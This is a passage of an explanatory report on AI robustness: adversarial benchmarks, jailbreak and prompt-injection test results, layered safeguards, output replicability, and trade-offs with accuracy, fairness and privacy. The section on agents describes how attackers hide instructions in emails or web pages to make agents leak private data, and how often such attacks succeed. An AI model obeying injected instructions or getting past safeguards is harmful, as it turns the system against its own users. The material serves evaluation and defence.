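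RobustBench argues that a fixed set of attacks can usually measure robustness accurately if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of defence it accepts. It adds that adaptive tests are slow and cannot be standardised. These are good reasons to keep a fixed benchmark, which makes models comparable and exposes weak defences with little effort. But Talluri mentions a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so a good benchmark score is best treated as an upper limit on a model's robustness. RobustBench also welcomes adaptive tests and describes them as complementary to fixed ones. How robustness is measured matters in practice wherever the law requires resistance to attack, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

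### Tests of language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer has tried to block. The attacker can write anything, so there is no natural limit on how much they can change the input. Evaluators therefore often measure how much time or money an attack takes.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's experts posed as attackers and found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. They took ten minutes to find an attack that got answers about biological misuse from one leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The two attacks worked about equally well, and the tests did not measure whether a novice could have used the answers to cause harm.

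This improvement did not extend to every system or subject. UK AISI found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that a single model could be much easier to break on other subjects than on biology. More capable models were not reliably more robust either. In one comparison, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. UK AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

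More recent tests show a similar spread. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports identical tests of four leading models' safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. That is encouraging, but a better-funded attacker might still succeed. In February 2026 UK AISI had announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the expert hours such attacks require.

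### Tests of agents

Agents face attacks from people other than their users. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. For example, it might send the attacker private data.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition to hijack agents in this way. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too,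 but not the other way round. A test built from attacks on weak models would therefore make strong models look safer than they are.

An earlier competition shows that the average success rate can be misleading, because an attacker who can reuse successful attacks does much better than the average contestant. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, of which just over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. The company Gray Swan, which published the results for each model, reports rates of about 4% to 6.5% for the ten weakest. But when the organisers built a benchmark from the competition data, its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested.

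Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chances, though more slowly than if each attempt were independent. According to figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 and VentureBeat reported, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 98% after only 20, so some of the tasks must have resisted attack much better than others. In a restricted coding environment, none of the attacks succeeded.

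Results have improved since then, at least for some developers. Anthropic reports that its later model Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model roughly matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt injection test. But when tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can become harder for outsiders to hijack while becoming more willing to help a malicious user, so a single score for "robustness to attack" would hide this difference.

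### What layered safeguards add

Since no single defence is reliable, developers combine several. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, use other models to monitor its inputs and outputs, ban abusive accounts, and pay outsiders to report new jailbreaks.

Suppose the model wrongly complies with 5% of attacks, the monitor misses 10% and account checks miss half. If these failures were independent, only 0.25% of attacks would get through. The real figure is likely to be higher, because attackers will look for an attack that defeats all the layers. The layers still help, because the attacker has to solve several problems at once and each failed attempt may lead to a ban. In the VentureBeat figures, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. That is a real improvement, but the rate is still far too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

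Monitoring also blocks some legitimate work. Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 while it tries to reduce false alarms. Restricting access can ease this conflict between safety and legitimate use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos.

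Layers that the developer controls do not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can switch off the monitoring and cheaply undo the model's refusal training, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. UK AISI therefore sees safeguards on the leading models mostly as a way to give society time to prepare for the same capabilities becoming widely available.

For both agents and ordinary predictive systems, some of the most useful layers of defense don't depend on the model. An agent without permission to make payments cannot send money to an attacker, even if the attacker deceives it completely. A hospital that strictly controls who can alter its image files makes it much harder for an attacker to hide a nodule, whatever the X-ray model's robust accuracy.

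## When can an AI system's output be replicated?

An AI system may give different answers to the same question, even when its inputs are ordinary and nobody is attacking it. People who want replicable output may mean any of four things.

| What should stay the same | What changes | Example with the X-ray system |
|---|---|---|
| The output for an identical input (repeatability) | Only the occasion | A hospital runs one image twice |
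| The decision for an equivalent input | Details that shouldn't matter | The hospital saves the image in another file format without losing any detail |
| The behaviour after an update | The version | The provider retrains the model |
| The result from a rebuilt system (reproducibility) | The team and its equipment | A university trains its own model by the provider's published method |

A system can meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, a customer-service agent could always give exactly the same answer to "Can I get a refund?" but a different answer to "I'd like my money back".

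### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Suppose "approve" scores 2, "refuse" scores 1 and no other token is plausible. The software draws "approve" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0, it skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

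The variation from random sampling is deliberate and easy to remove. Users can set the temperature to 0 if the provider allows it, or fix the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random draws. An ordinary X-ray classifier doesn't sample.

### Rounding and server load

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation to the way servers handle many users at once.

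1. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time. But 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010.
2. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The busier the server, the larger the batch.
3. The chip divides up its additions differently for different batch sizes, because the fastest arrangement for a large batch is slow for a small one. The logits for one request therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service.
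4. If two tokens are almost tied, this slight difference can change which one scores higher. Each token affects the ones after it, so the rest of the answer may change too.

When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last digit. This counts against a common explanation that outputs vary because a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also repeat its answers, but users can't control what other people send.

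To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The company fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

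The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. In one *LLM-42* (2026) test, a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced the ten others in its batch through the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why companies mostly use deterministic methods for debugging and verification. Newer methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size and shape of batches instead of replacing all the kernels, and produces 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant approach.

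Software with a "deterministic mode" may still give different results for the same input. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if, with a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler always give identical logits. They tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, in four configurations. Three of the four matched in every comparison with one Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every type of test with one Gemma model. When the software processed a prompt in pieces of different sizes, vLLM's mode matched in none of 90 comparisons. Different logits don't always produce different text, so these failures may be harmless, but a buyer should test the mode with the model it plans to use. Qin and colleagues also built a system that matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower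 than the standard software.

Hardware also affects whether output can be replicated, especially by an independent team with different chips. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size at temperature 0. Results varied substantially with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, but hardly at all with 32-bit numbers, which take up twice the memory. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are particularly sensitive, because an early rounding difference can change the reasoning that follows and the final answer.

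An X-ray classifier is much less sensitive to rounding. It may change the score by a tiny amount, but this affects whether the X-ray is flagged only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold.

### A case approved in 70% of runs

Suppose an AI system that assesses loan applications approves one borderline applicant in 70% of runs, and that the runs are independent. Two runs agree if both approve or both refuse, which has probability

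0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

Five runs all agree with probability

0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.17.

Average accuracy can hide this variation. For example, a lender's system might judge 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly in every run, while the other 100 deserve a loan but get one in only 70% of runs. Accuracy would average 97% and typically vary by only about half a percentage point from run to run. But if the lender ran the system again, about 42 people would get a different decision.

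Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of stability for AI agents with a score called outcome consistency. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share p of runs, the score is

C = (2p − 1)²,

and the overall score is the average across tasks. C is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two runs have the same outcome with probability (1 + C)/2, so p = 0.7 gives C = 0.16 and the same 58% agreement as before.

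An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks scores 1 for consistency, while one that completes each task in 60% of runs scores 0.04, even though both are 60% accurate. The consistent agent is easier to manage because users can learn which tasks not to give it.

### Agents that take a different route each time

An agent's runs can diverge at many points because each action affects what the agent sees next. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each unaltered task five times with their 15 models, which date from early 2024 to mid-2026. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a problem.

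These scores may still be too high. The tests used a temperature of 0 wherever possible, and agents in ordinary use often run at higher settings. Using only five runs also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but would average 0.2 when measured this way. On the other hand, one of the two benchmarks, GAIA, involves browsing the live web, so some of the variation may come from changes in web pages rather than in the agent.

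The effect of rewording also depends on the task. Most leading models handled reworded requests well on the other benchmark, a customer-service simulation, but several handled them much worse on GAIA. A refund request allows only a few valid actions, but a slightly different reading of a research question can lead to a completely different search.

Variation between runs makes it hard to tell which agent is better. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one agent scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a standard set of programming tasks and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. A reported improvement of two or three points could therefore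 be chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports an estimate of about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed because random error shrinks only with the square root of that number.

### Updates behind an unchanged name

Many organisations use a model through a provider's API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. The provider can change the model behind a name without changing the name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces variation only within one version.

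One study found that all nine API providers it examined offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request was the one used in the published safety tests. Even if the weights stay the same, a provider may change the model's standing instructions, safety filters or numerical precision. Of seven companies that host other developers' models, only one disclosed the precision it used.

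*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 API services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities normally fluctuate around an average, so a lasting shift suggests a change. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed a change, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the changes may have made no practical difference.

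Other changes do affect results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through the same API name in August and October 2025, using long conversations with simulated users who were becoming delusional. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

A simple measure of the effect of an update is the share of test requests on which the outcome changes. *RADE* (2026) writes this as

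D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t gives for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. This can reveal changes that accuracy misses. If an update corrects 30 decisions and spoils 30 others, accuracy stays the same but 60 people are affected. A high D is not necessarily bad, since the new outcomes may be better, but it shows which cases need checking.

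Testers should first run the old version twice to see how often its output changes. In the loan example, 4.2% of decisions differ between two runs with no update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites 2023 data in which unchanged GPT versions gave different outputs in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats.

Providers could solve much of the problem by keeping old versions available. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a content hash, a code calculated from its files that changes if the files do. A customer can record the code and keep using that version. However, an old version keeps its weaknesses, including vulnerability to attacks discovered since its release. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers test each update automatically against their own safety and performance standards before adopting it. They can do this only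 if the provider lets them delay the update.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Rebuilding a system introduces another kind of variation. Training usually starts from partly random weights, and the data rarely determine a single best model, a problem researchers call underspecification. The result is model multiplicity, in which many models are about equally accurate overall but disagree on individual cases.

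Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on medical images, including chest X-rays, in sets of 50. The models in each set differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer. In the main experiments, all but two of the 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their set. But the share of images on which the models in a set did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models.

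The 50% figure counts an image as unstable if even one of the 50 models disagreed, so any two models would disagree less often. The ultrasound test set also had only 156 images, too few to reveal modest differences in accuracy.

In well-calibrated groups of models, two models should disagree about as often as they make errors. If an X-ray model is 90% accurate, a university that rebuilds it perfectly should therefore expect about one answer in ten to differ from the original's. Requiring the rebuilt model to match the original's accuracy within a stated margin would make more sense than requiring identical answers.

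*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that multiplicity is inherent in training and not the provider's failure. But a patient whose result depends on a random seed has reason to want a second opinion. Lockfisch and colleagues combined up to ten models and gave an answer only when all agreed. This improved accuracy on the answered cases and usually made the answers more stable, but left more cases for doctors. It also could not catch errors that all the models shared, which remained a problem for the chest X-rays.

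### When identical output is the wrong goal

A system can make the same mistake every time. In *SaaS-Bench*, one agent scored 0.10 on the expenses task in all three runs. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistency scores mean little without a measure of competence. Variation can even help a user catch an error that repetition would hide, because getting two different answers to the same question is a reason to check.

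Making a system deterministic also doesn't make a borderline decision less arbitrary. With a fixed seed, the applicant who was approved in 70% of runs would be either approved every time or refused every time, depending on the seed. It is better for the lender to run the system several times and follow the majority. For this applicant, two majority votes of five runs each agree 73% of the time, and two votes of 25 runs each agree 97% of the time. Voting doesn't make the outcome more repeatable when the system approves a case in half its runs, and if most runs are biased in the same direction, it makes the biased result more frequent. A split vote may be most useful as a reason to pass the case to a person.

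Some variation is harmless, like the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent uses, the details it enters into each tool, and its final text. A refund agent should give the same amount every time for the same request, but the wording of its apology can vary. The sequence of tools matters more if someone may later have to reconstruct the decision for an inquiry. In a brainstorming tool, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, variety is part of the purpose.

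### Why the demand stops at the intended use

The intended use determines which parts of the output have to be replicable. The same language model might help one company think of product names and another decide on refunds, so a single requirement for the model would be too strict for the first company or too lax for the second.

Limiting the demand for replicable output to stated conditions also makes it testable. Output can depend on the chips, the software version and the number of users, and no provider can test every combination. Under Singapore's definition, in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*, a repeatable system performs its required functions consistently "under stated conditions" and for a specific period. The X-ray provider that allows one changed flag in 1,000 images, for example, could limit that promise to two named types of chip.

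Replicable answers may have no value when a system is used outside its intended purpose. If a hospital sends a knee X-ray to a model built for chest X-rays, the system should reject the image every time rather than repeat a lung diagnosis.

The limit could become a loophole if providers drew it too narrowly. A lender's system might repeat its decisions almost perfectly on applicants who are clearly creditworthy or clearly not, but vary on borderline applicants. Borderline applicants are part of the intended use, so a replicability test should include enough of them to show how often decisions about them change.

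## Does robustness come at the expense of accuracy, fairness or privacy?

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the most damaging altered versions of its training examples, usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Researchers have also linked it to wider gaps between groups and to leaks of information about the training data. The evidence is strongest for the loss of accuracy, at least in image models.

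### Why accuracy and robustness might conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the conflict can be unavoidable, because an accurate classifier and a robust one may need different features of the data. They describe an artificial task with two equally common labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each a random number with a variance of 1 and an average slightly above zero for one label and slightly below zero for the other. For example, there could be 10,000 weak features, with averages of +0.03 and −0.03.

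1. One weak feature alone gives the right label only about 51% of the time. But the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so it typically lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and is right 99.9% of the time.
2. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 turns the averages of +0.03 into −0.03, and the reverse. A classifier that relies on the weak features is now wrong 99.9% of the time.
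3. The same attack is too small to turn the strong feature's +1 into −1. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both advantages. The strong feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of ordinary cases, where the weak ones are right, and in about 95% of attacked cases, where the strong one is right. The classifier can't tell whether a contradiction comes from an ordinary case or an attacked one. If it follows the strong feature in a fifth of contradictions, it gets 1% of ordinary cases wrong (a fifth of 5%) and only 19% of attacked cases right (a fifth of 95%). In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier that is at least 1 − δ accurate on ordinary cases is at most δp/(1 − p) accurate under attack. More data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

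### Better methods or more data

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image datasets are not like this task. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets, using the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. Apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images, the distance between classes was at least three times the size of the attack in every dataset.

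If different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate. It is also robust to changes smaller than r, because a changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other. Hornischer's proof does not rule out such a classifier, because no realistic images lie between the classes. However, these datasets are tidy, and there is probably no such gap between X-rays of healthy and diseased lungs. The classifier also has to know every possible image in each class, which a real model has to learn from examples.

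Yang and colleagues therefore blame training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones, while an ordinary model classified 93.8% of new images correctly. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised an adversarially trained model's accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 91.7% to 93.1%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%.

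Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) emphasise the shortage of data more in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They show that even correct extra examples can increase the error of a model that has too few. Suppose an outcome always equals the first of two inputs, and the second is irrelevant. A model with no data gives both inputs a weight of 0. It is then trained on a correct example in which both inputs and the outcome are 1. The smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½, so the first weight moves closer to its correct value of 1, but the second moves away from its correct value of 0. If the second input varies much more than the first in real cases, the model's total error rises. With enough examples to determine both weights, the problem disappears.

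Their remedy is to label 500,000 extra images with an ordinary model, then train a second model adversarially on the original and new images.

| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with the extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images cut the loss in accuracy from 7.9 percentage points to 3.4. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the method eliminates this loss, but only for linear regression without noise.

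### The cost today

Neither reply has removed the conflict in practice. Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the test, and only two beat their undefended counterparts, by 0.4 points each. About half the pairings are approximate, but the exact ones alone still give average losses of 4 to 14 points. The loss has shrunk over the years, though all these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

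Training for extra robustness can also reduce accuracy by more than it improves robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that training one leading method against stronger attacks lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 82.1% to 78.8%, and raised its accuracy under attack only from 50.7% to 51.1%. Adding training data may improve robustness only slowly. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models and found that ten times more training data reduced the success of attacks by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Those tests used black-box attacks, including masks and ordinary corruptions, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

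Recent theory is more favourable to Yang and colleagues. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider classifiers whose decision boundary can take any shape. They prove that training against changes of size ε moves the boundary away from the best possible one by at most a multiple of ε if the best boundary is smooth, and a multiple of √ε if it has corners. Making ε four times smaller therefore cuts the limit to a quarter in the smooth case and to a half in the case with corners. The result limits how far the boundary moves, but doesn't limit how many errors the classifier makes. The version for finite data also needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input features, so it guarantees little for images with thousands of pixels.

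The effect on accuracy also depends on which changes the model has to withstand. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a model against rotated and shifted images, its accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, while its accuracy on the worst rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. The conflict between robustness and accuracy is best established for tiny pixel changes chosen by an attacker, and it should not be assumed to hold for robustness in general.

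### Who loses the accuracy

Suppose robust training lowers an X-ray model's accuracy from 95% to 93% for 90% of patients, and from 94% to 74% for the other 10%. The gap between the groups grows from 1 point to 19, but overall accuracy falls by only 3.8 points, from 94.9% to 91.1%, which could be mistaken for a normal tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. Among 10,000 patients, the smaller group accounts for 200 of the 380 extra errors.

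*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10, even though its classes all have the same number of images.

| Error rate | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, ordinary training | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Unaltered images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| Attacked images, ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked images, adversarial training | 82.7% | 34.3% |

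Cats were harder to recognise from the start. They lost more accuracy than cars and gained less protection.

Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose a single measurement averages −3 in the compact class and +3 in the spread-out class, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The threshold that minimises total errors is about −0.78, which misclassifies 1.3% of the compact class and 3.0% of the spread-out class. If an attacker can shift every measurement by 1, robust training sets the threshold as if the averages were −2 and +2, which moves it to −0.34. On unaltered cases, the error rate is then 0.4% for the compact class and 4.7% for the spread-out class. The average error rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, but the gap between the classes more than doubles.

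*GF-Score* (2026) cites gaps of more than 30 points between classes in accuracy under attack, and *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) cites evidence that training against larger changes widens the gaps between classes. A model that recognises cars better than cats isn't unfair to anyone, but a medical model could lose the most accuracy on patients whose lungs are already scarred, because their X-rays are harder to read.

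Evidence on fairness between groups of people is more mixed. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models to predict which of 45,222 people earned more than $50,000 a year. An ordinary neural network predicted high earnings for men more often than for women, with a gap of 18.6 percentage points. An attack on numerical details such as age and working hours widened this gap by 5.6 points. Adversarial training limited that increase to 0.6 points but barely changed the gap without an attack, which was still 18.3 points.

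Rivas and Frank then added a limit on the gap during training. Under attack, this cut the gap from 18.9 points to 9.6. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high earners and on everyone else, fell from 74.2% to 71.1%, still well above the undefended model's 62.8%. But the limit reversed another measure of fairness. Among actual high earners, the model had recognised men more often by 9.9 points, and it now recognised women more often by 9.8. These figures come from one dataset and three training runs, so the sizes may differ elsewhere. They show why a developer should check error rates for each group as well as the measure that training was designed to improve.

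Developers can reduce the gaps by giving difficult classes more weight or by training the model against attacks of a different size for those classes, according to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025). But fairness measures can weaken robustness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that giving an underrepresented group more influence on the model can make that group easier to attack, partly because its cases may move closer to the decision boundary.

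### Fairness at a second hospital

A model that is fair at one hospital may be unfair at another, even if nobody changes it. Suppose it detects 80% of nodules in X-rays from a hospital's main machine and 60% in those from an older mobile one, with the same rates for men and women. A hospital that tests it only on the main machine finds no difference between the sexes. At a second hospital, the mobile machine takes 70% of women's X-rays and 10% of men's. There, the model detects 66% of women's nodules and 78% of men's.

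A fairness measure can also change when the model's error rates do not. If a model has the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate in two groups, a formula that Rivas and Frank derive reduces to

gap in flag rates = (difference in disease rates) × (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If a model detects 80% of cases and falsely flags 10% of healthy people in both groups, it flags men and women equally often at a hospital where the disease is equally common in both. At a second hospital, where 20% of men and 10% of women have the disease, it flags 24% of men and 17% of women. That difference may well be justified, but a rule requiring equal flag rates would accept the model at the first hospital and reject it at the second. A fairness claim therefore needs to specify the domain where it holds and the tolerance it allows, just as an accuracy claim does.

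### Who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If all the training records came from a cancer clinic, a successful attack reveals that the person was a patient there.

These attacks work because models usually do better on examples they were trained on. Robust training can increase the difference because it makes the model's answers stable around each training example, and this stability may not extend to new examples. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) describes a robust CIFAR-10 model with an accuracy of 99% on training images and 87% on new ones, compared with 100% and 95% for an ordinary model. Suppose an attacker has equal numbers of training images and new ones, and guesses that an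 image was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. The attacker is right 56% of the time for the robust model and 52.5% for the ordinary one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the attacker's advantage more than doubles, from 2.5 to 6 percentage points.

Song and colleagues tried better attacks that also used the model's confidence and its answers to altered images. All six defences they tested increased the risk, including three with proofs of robustness. On three datasets, the attacker's advantage was up to 2, 3.5 and 4.5 times as large as for an undefended model. This is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to one defence, but a multiple can sound alarming even when the original advantage is small. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), later research found that the increase depends on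 the size of the changes used in training and on the amount of training data.

The link is also weaker for model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct the training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models leak far less than expected from their robustness. Gains in robustness therefore don't necessarily reduce privacy.

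Differential privacy formally guarantees a limit on how much any one person's record can affect the trained model. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) notes that it often makes models less useful and takes a lot of computation. *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (2025) found that harder examples are more exposed to membership inference, so a patient with an unusual X-ray could face both more errors and a greater risk to privacy.

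### Deciding when the conflict is real

Where accuracy and robustness conflict, NIST (2023) asks organisations to balance them according to how they will use the system. It adds that analysis can be used to measure a trade-off but not to decide how to resolve it, and that the decision should be transparent and justifiable. NIST does not specify how many ordinary errors are worth accepting to prevent one successful attack. It also treats reporting accuracy separately for different parts of the data as optional, and sets no limit on how much one group may lose for the benefit of the rest.

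The first of these choices depends heavily on how common attacks are. With the CIFAR-10 figures from Raghunathan and colleagues, adversarial training gives higher overall accuracy than ordinary training only if attackers have altered more than about 15% of the images, or about 6% when training includes the extra unlabelled images. If an error on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the 6% threshold falls to about 0.6%. A service that checks identity documents might well face that many attacks. A hospital is unlikely to receive that many doctored X-rays, and it could restrict access to its image files without reducing the model's accuracy.

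For fairness, a decision-maker can decide before seeing the results how much accuracy each group may lose. A limit of four points for every group would reject the X-ray model that lost 20 points for a tenth of its patients, while the same limit on overall accuracy would accept it. Limits for each group require enough test cases from that group to measure the loss, so a hospital with few patients from one group may have to combine its data with other hospitals'.

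## How are robustness and explainability related?

An explanation is useful only if it stays roughly the same under changes that shouldn't matter, so explanations need to be robust. Explanations can also help make a model more robust by revealing that it relies on something that will fail in other settings, though neither explainability nor robustness guarantees the other.

Freiesleben and Grote's proposed definition of robustness covers explanations as well as predictions, because an explanation can be the target that has to stay stable. For the X-ray system, the target might be the position of the box around a suspicious shadow, and the modifier might be the pixel values. The provider might allow the box to move by at most a centimetre when no pixel changes by more than 1%.

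### Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on the output. For an image, these scores form a heat map, often called a saliency map. The simplest method calculates how steeply the model's output score S changes with each pixel, |∂S/∂xᵢ|, and treats steeper slopes as a sign of importance. Integrated gradients adds up these slopes along a path from a reference image, such as a plain grey one, to the actual image. LIME and SHAP need no access to the model's internals. LIME, for example, runs the model on many altered versions of the input and fits a simple model to the results.

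A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For example, a lender might say, "we would have approved the loan if your savings had been £2,000 higher". This gives the applicant something to aim for, which a list of influential inputs may not do.

### Different explanations for the same prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked explanations instead of predictions.

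1. They took a correctly classified photograph and its saliency map.
2. They calculated which way to change each pixel to alter the map most, for instance by moving its centre.
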